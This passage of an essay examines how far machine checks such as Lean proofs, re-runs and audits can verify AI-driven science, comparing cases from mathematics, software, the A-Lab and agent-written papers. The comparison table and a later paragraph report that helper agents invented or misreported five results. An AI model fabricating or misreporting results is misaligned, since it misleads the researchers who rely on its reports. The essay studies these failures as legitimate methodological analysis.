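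A laboratory could also test its whole analysis with samples whose identity it already knows. Staff could load a disordered magnesium and nickel oxide from a supplier, label it as an unknown product and see whether the software wrongly reports the ordered compound. Twenty such samples would take less than three hours of X-ray time at the A-Lab's scanning speed. The results would give readers an error rate for the identification step. Readers could not get that rate from the logs of the real experiments, because nobody knows the right answers for those.

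This kind of testing takes expert time, and so does examining the doubtful cases it reveals. Leeman and colleagues note that if people have to analyse every sample, a robot laboratory may be no faster than an ordinary one. The A-Lab produced about 21 samples a day. If a careful refinement took a chemist half a day, analysing the samples from the 17-day run would have taken one person about 176 working days, or roughly eight months.

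## Which fields the checks could cover and where judgment is still needed

Machines can check nearly everything that decides whether a theorem is true, but much less of what decides whether a powder is a new material. Lean's official kernel can re-check a library of more than two million lines in about half an hour, while carefully analysing the A-Lab's samples would have taken one chemist about eight months.

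### The cases side by side

| Case | Checked | Assumed | Errors the check caught | Errors it let through | Who noticed, and how long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | Every step of a rewritten proof | The definitions, and one statement copied by hand between proof assistants | Hundreds of small errors and one serious one in the original proof | None known | The project's own team, in about eleven years of formalising |
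| Collatz "disproof" | A formal proof, by two checkers | That no proof could exploit bugs in both checkers | None | The whole false result | Its author knew of the bug; another programmer reported it after three days |
| Navier–Stokes | A Lean proof of the official problem statement | That the Lean proof follows the paper | None reported | At least two estimates that differ between paper and code | Three outside researchers, within a month |
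| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Lean proofs of about 42 per cent of the main results | That the other arguments hold | Unknown, because OpenAI did not list failed attempts | A sign error affecting three manuscripts, and faults in fourteen more | OpenAI or outside experts (accounts differ), within a day |
| Riemann Hypothesis | 17 million lines of proof of the library's own statement | The library's definitions and the checkers | None reported | None known | Nobody has reported an error |
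| xv6 | Compiled code, against limits on what the screen may show | A model of the computer | 13 bugs | A theorem that assumed a fresh disk at every restart; early models of disk and memory that were too orderly | An agent, near the end of a 102-day project; the researchers' own tests |
| Published social science | The numbers in 145 papers | That the data and measures were sound | Numbers that analysts could not closely match, in 28 per cent of papers | Coding errors that reproduce perfectly | Outside analysts, years after publication |
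| Two machine-learning papers by agents | Results and logs | That the experiments answered the question | Five results that helper agents had invented or misreported | A conclusion broader than the experiments, and a measure that may be circular | Authors of the original papers, when they reviewed the work |
| A-Lab | X-ray patterns, against the intended compounds | That a good fit meant a new compound | 17 failed syntheses | Known or disordered compounds presented as new | An outside chemist, soon after publication; the correction took almost 26 months |

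In five of the nine rows, people outside the team that made the claim exposed the surviving errors. They could because they had the proof, the code or the measurements. Publishing these materials therefore did about as much good as the automatic check.

"None known" is stronger evidence in some rows than in others. Other people have had more than a decade to find a fault in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, but only days to find one in the Riemann proof. The table also can't be used to estimate error rates, since most of these cases attracted attention because they were famous or disputed.

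### Mathematics, software and simulation

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a research roadmap from July 2026, separates verification from validation. Verification checks whether people and programs did the work correctly, while validation checks whether the result matches physical reality, which only measurement can settle. According to the roadmap, this is why the strongest claims of discovery by AI have come from mathematics and computing.

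Formal proof covers more of pure mathematics and theoretical computer science than of other fields, because claims in those two fields are about things that mathematicians have defined. Anyone can re-run the check, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one and that the printed argument matches the code.

They also have to work out what a theorem means for other fields. On 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a proposed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. The Hindustan Times reported that the hypothesis matters to fields from computational biology to database management. A proof checker could confirm the disproof, but a biologist would still need somebody to find a faster algorithm that works on real data.

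Software comes next, provided someone can write down what the program should do. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* examines lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. It reports two bugs, both outside the proofs. One was in a part with no specification and could let an attacker make the program unusable. The other was a memory error in the software that runs compiled Lean programs.

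Using a second proof assistant does not remove this kind of gap. Kaashoek and Zeldovich recently moved the whole xv6 proof from Rocq to Lean, which makes it less likely that a bug in one proof assistant hid a mistake. But both versions rely on the same kind of model of the computer. It assumes, for example, that a power failure never leaves a disk sector (the smallest block the disk writes) half old and half new. Neither proof applies to a real disk that breaks this rule.

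In simulation and machine learning, developers can log every run, and others can re-run the code or repeat the experiment with new random seeds. Formal proof can sometimes show that a program solves its equations to a stated accuracy, but not that the equations describe a real storm or bridge. Eigner and colleagues note that a physical simulator's answer does not even establish that its settings are the ones in the paper. In machine learning, somebody must also judge whether a benchmark score measures the ability named in the paper's title.

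### Data, laboratories and the past

Re-running is also the main way to check statistical analyses, if the authors share their data. Eigner and colleagues describe a tool that runs each analysis in both Python and the statistics language R. An AI writes all the code before either program runs, so it can't adjust a setting after seeing a result. If the analysis plan doesn't say which family of tests to use, the tool runs two versions and reports both. Agreement between Python and R shows that the computation is right for those data and that plan, but not that the plan was sensible or that a survey question measured what its authors thought it did.

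Outsiders can repeat a laboratory's analysis from its logs and raw measurements, but replicating the experiment requires fresh materials. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* recommends that someone check an agent's understanding of the situation against measurements the agent does not control before it takes a step with serious consequences. Ross King's group did something similar when it tested the robot Adam's conclusions on purified proteins.

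The roadmap also describes a compound that an AI model designed and its developers highlighted. Critics argued that it had the same structure as a material known for decades, which was in the model's training data. Repeating the synthesis would only have produced the same compound, so somebody had to compare it with the older literature to find out whether it was new.

Even the basic tools for autonomous laboratories are unfinished. In July 2026 the network behind the roadmap assessed the fourteen goals it had set a year earlier. It counted none as achieved, six as partly achieved, seven as open, and one as overtaken by events and reworded. It added four goals, including verification and validation at every stage of an experiment, and safety screening at the point where a digital design becomes a physical experiment. It also knew of no AI agent that had made a new discovery and confirmed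 it by experiment without human help.

In clinical trials, researchers can fix the plan in advance, log how they assigned patients and let others repeat the analysis. But repeating the trial itself requires new patients and often takes years, and if the treatment saves lives, doctors can't ethically withhold it from a second group. A complete record also won't show whether a blood test was a good stand-in for survival.

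Field studies are harder to repeat. An ecologist who counts birds on an island after a storm can't recreate the storm. Other people can check some of the counts from photographs, but they still have to judge whether the birds left because of the storm or something else that happened that year.

Historians can't re-run past events, but they can repeat the interpretation of the evidence. Software can record which archives an AI agent searched and confirm that a quotation matches the document, but the document may be false. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla showed that the Donation of Constantine, which supposedly recorded a Roman emperor's gift of power to the pope, was a forgery. Part of his evidence was that its Latin belonged to a later age. An AI system could compare the language of thousands of documents in this way. A historian would still have to weigh the result, because a genuine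 text can contain later words if a copyist updated it.

### Writing scientific arguments in Lean

Formal proof could cover more of the sciences if researchers stated their assumptions about the world and used a proof assistant to check only what follows from them. *Axioms for physical reasoning* (2026) does this for the Seiberg–Witten solution, which describes how certain quantum fields behave at low energy. It states the physical assumptions as conditions of the theorem, so a reader can see what the conclusion depends on.

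Machine-checking a physics proof only helps if the formal version keeps the physics. In one example from *FormalScience* (2026), a problem about an electric charge became a Lean statement about an ordinary function of two numbers, without any of the vector calculus. The proof was correct but established much less than the original argument. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) concludes that scientific judgment and evidence are still needed to decide whether the definitions express the intended physics and whether the model fits observations.

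In chemistry, *MolLean* (Li and Bian, 2026) describes a language in which an AI reasons about a molecule one step at a time. A program based on Lean checks each change to the molecule's structure and rejects invalid ones. The system can confirm that a step produces the structure the AI described, but it accepts laboratory measurements without checking them and keeps them separate from what it has checked.

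Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), a group of chemists in Moscow, tried the approach on whole scientific questions in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*. They gave four everyday problems to two AI agents, one based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the other on GPT-6.1 Sol. For each problem, the agent had to propose a model, separate the facts it was given from the assumptions it had added, and prove its answer in Lean. A person then read the assumptions and conclusions in Lean code and accepted them or sent them back. Working separately, both agents ended with an accepted proof for every problem. The person read 16 to 97 lines each time, while the full proofs ran from 115 to 428 lines.

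Only one of the problems involves chemistry. It asks when to add salt to a litre of water on a stove so that it boils as soon as possible. Both agents concluded that adding the salt immediately is no slower than adding it later. However, one proof assumes 20 to 50 grams of salt per kilogram of water and the other assumes 10 grams per litre, so neither covers the amount of salt in the other. A cook relying on the result would have to read the assumptions to notice this.

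### How the coffee question moved to the mug

Another of the problems asks how long a cup of coffee takes to cool from 90 to 60 degrees Celsius. The agents had to choose the cup themselves. They both assumed a room at 20 degrees and the standard rule that coffee loses heat in proportion to how much warmer it is than the room. The coffee starts 70 degrees above room temperature, so after time t it is

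70 × e^(−kt)

degrees above it. It reaches 60 degrees when this equals 40, and solving for t gives

t = ln(7/4) / k, or about 0.56 / k.

Lean can check this step completely. The answer now depends on k, the rate of heat loss per degree divided by the heat needed to warm the contents by one degree.

The Claude agent chose a 250-millilitre cylindrical cup with a radius of 4 centimetres. It assumed that the cup loses 25 watts per square metre for each degree of difference from room temperature, and that the mug stores no heat. If heat leaves through the top and sides but not the base, the loss is about 0.44 watts per degree. Warming the coffee by one degree takes about 1,045 joules, so the cooling constant k is about 0.00042 per second and the coffee takes about 22 minutes to cool. The GPT agent assumed that the mug also stores heat, and its central estimate was 30 to 32 minutes.

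Both proofs are valid, and the question allowed each agent to choose its own cup. A person with a real cup has to decide which assumptions fit it, and the mug matters a good deal. Suppose the Claude agent's coffee is in a 300-gram ceramic mug that takes 270 joules to warm by one degree. If the mug starts as hot as the coffee, the two together must lose 1,315 joules to cool by one degree, and the coffee takes about 28 minutes to reach 60 degrees. If the mug starts at room temperature and warms up quickly, the coffee drops to about 76 degrees almost at once and reaches 60 in about 16 minutes.

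Someone who disagrees with the answer of 22 minutes therefore has no reason to reread the algebra. They only need to dispute the mug, and they could settle that with a thermometer in half an hour. This is better than an informal estimate, where the reader can't tell whether the author forgot the mug or left it out on purpose. But a reviewer who didn't think of the mug would have accepted either proof.

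The agents can also agree because they share an assumption. In a third problem, somebody draws ten black balls from a box of 50 and asks how likely the next one is to be black. The only other information is that black balls make up three-quarters of such boxes on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Both agents assumed the same bell-like spread of boxes and got 313/384, or 81.5 per cent. If the boxes instead held 32, 33, 42 or 43 black balls equally often, the mean would be the same and the standard deviation almost the same, but the answer would be about 80.3 per cent. The difference is small here, but comparing the agents' answers did not reveal it.

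The agents disagreed most about the number of fish in an unstudied lake. Each could request surveys, and a simulation supplied the results. The Claude agent's central estimate was about 5,870 fish. The GPT agent's was about 3,390, with a likely range of 2,554 to 4,399. Differences in the surveys they requested may explain part of the gap. Both also assumed that the lake held exactly eight kinds of fish, so a ninth kind would undermine both proofs.

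Medvedev and colleagues point out that a Lean proof derives consequences from assumptions, whereas in most science, researchers start with observations and look for the theory that best explains them. No amount of data proves a theory, so Lean can check such an argument only after someone has accepted a further assumption, such as a model of how measurements vary by chance. Medvedev and colleagues suggest that experts could certify common assumptions and store them in databases. That would save work on widely used assumptions, such as the heat capacity of water, but not on those specific to one case, such as the properties of a particular mug.

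### The judgments that remain

Researchers choose their questions before there is anything to check. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* cites a large analysis in which researchers who used AI published more papers and received more citations, while the range of topics that scientists studied narrowed. Even if every one of those papers were correct, the narrowing would still be a loss because some topics would be neglected.

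Researchers also have to decide what their words and measures mean. In the A-Lab's paper, "novel" turned out to mean new to a prediction platform. The imaginary clinic made a similar mistake when it counted people as "attending" unless they had cancelled. A record can show which definition a team used, but it takes someone who knows the subject well to see when that definition is wrong.

Judgment is still needed to decide whether an experiment tests its claim. The agent that studied personality traits in language models recorded its work and measured what it said it would measure. The reviewer objected that its word lists might make success almost automatic. He didn't need to re-run anything to see this, and a re-run would not have revealed it.

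Someone also has to decide what follows from a result. A clinic might think a gain of two percentage points in attendance is worth the price of a text message but not of a phone call, and it can't make that decision from a p-value alone. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas said the release of OpenAI's manuscripts began a new era for mathematics, while the Association for Human Mathematics called the release a display of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. More Lean proofs would do little to resolve this disagreement, because it is about what mathematics is for.

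### Testing the four decision points

Eigner and colleagues accept that people can't read everything and propose that they decide at four points:

1. Before the work starts, a person states the claims, what would count as success, and any wording that the AI must not interpret for itself.
2. After the tools have run, the person reviews how the AI interpreted ambiguous wording and what each piece of code literally checks.
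3. An audit then lists every mismatch between claim and artefact. The person decides whether to try again, accept the mismatch with a label, openly change the claim, or stop.
4. At the end, the person accepts or rejects the verdicts and decides what to change in the paper.

Their example shows why the second point is useful. They gave their system the claim that the largest value of x·e^(−x), for x of 0 or more, is 0.37. The maximum is 1/e, about 0.3679, so the claim is false if "0.37" means exactly 37/100 but true if it is a rounded figure. The system tested both readings instead of choosing the easier one. In under two minutes it refuted the first and proved the second, but only the claim's author can say which was meant.

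The four points would probably have exposed several errors in the earlier cases. An audit would have listed the fifth derivative in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code, although this is a weak test because Eigner and colleagues designed the audit around that example. It would also have flagged the machine-learning agent that tried six signals and drew a conclusion about all possible signals. The other mathematical tools would very probably have failed to confirm the false Collatz disproof that Lean accepted, and the system refers such disagreements to a person.

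The xv6 project shows that leaving a decision to a person works only if that person reads what they are meant to judge. An agent had written down that the theorem assumed a fresh disk at every restart, but the researchers had not read the whole list of assumptions.

Other errors would have passed all four decision points. If an analysis plan treats the code 9 as an answer when it means a refusal, a script that follows the plan will pass the audit. The circular measure of personality traits and a badly chosen mug would pass for the same reason. Eigner and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover whether a model describes the real system. At a fifth decision point, before the first experiment, someone could ask what result would show that the claim is false and whether this set-up could produce it, but they would need to know the field to decide.

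The framework also assumes that a responsible person knows what each claim was meant to say. A researcher who uses AI as an assistant does know, but there may be no such person when a company releases 372 families of results from its model. At five minutes per decision, one reviewer could make all four decisions for every family in about 124 hours, or three working weeks. That is far less time than reading the manuscripts would take, but an outside reviewer would often be guessing what the model's wording meant.

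There is little evidence so far about how well the method works. Eigner and colleagues ran only its first stage, on two short claims, and the same AI wrote the code for all three tools. They have not measured how many mismatches the method finds, or how many a careful reader would find without it.

### Whether AI judgment could earn trust

An optimist can accept all this and still argue that human judgment is a poor standard. Mathematicians accepted Kempe's flawed proof for eleven years. Referees approved the A-Lab's claims, and experienced researchers working without AI missed most of the known errors in the papers they checked. Experts also rarely record how confident they were, so nobody can tell afterwards whose judgment deserved trust.

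An AI system can record every judgment with its reasons before anyone knows the outcome. Developers can ask it the same question a thousand times, change one detail and see whether the answer changes. They can test it on thousands of past cases, whereas a human referee may judge a few dozen papers a year and seldom learn which ones held up. If its judgments prove more accurate than experts', people should rely on it more, just as they came to rely on proof checkers.

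A judge who predicts how likely each of many studies is to replicate can be scored after the replications. The score is the average squared gap between the prediction and the outcome (1 for success and 0 for failure), so lower is better. A judge who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. One who answers 80 per cent for half the studies and 20 per cent for the rest, and is right about those rates, scores 0.16. Overconfident answers of 95 and 5 per cent for the same studies would score about 0.18. Eigner and colleagues propose something similar for their own method, using sets of claims whose correct verdicts are fixed before the run.

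The evidence for this reply comes from tests where somebody already knows the answer. The best AI reviewer in Litvak's test caught 71 of 100 planted errors, and a coding agent reproduced 78 per cent of a set of reproducible papers. But *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* reports that agents did worse than random guessing on some reproducibility tests. Even when AI judgment is right, the problem may not get fixed. In the machine-learning test, one agent responded to a sound objection from its own AI reviewer mainly by adding caveats.

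These tests do not show that AI is good at choosing questions, deciding what a measure means or judging whether an experiment tests its claim. Most such judgments can't be checked against a known answer, and for some the outcome is known only decades later. Outcomes can also be disputed. For example, one group of chemists counted 3 successes at the A-Lab and another counted 38, so the score for an AI's prediction of the lab's success rate would depend on whose count was used.

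People can record and score human predictions too, so this advantage is not unique to AI. AI makes it cheaper to collect many judgments under the same conditions, but finding out whether they were right costs as much as before. Even SCORE could replicate only a small share of its eligible papers.

The choice of which studies to repeat can also distort the score. If a funder pays only for projects that an AI judge recommends, it will learn how often the judge's recommendations were wrong, but not how often its rejections were. The funder could find out by also paying for a random sample of the rejected projects, although it would have to wait for them to finish.
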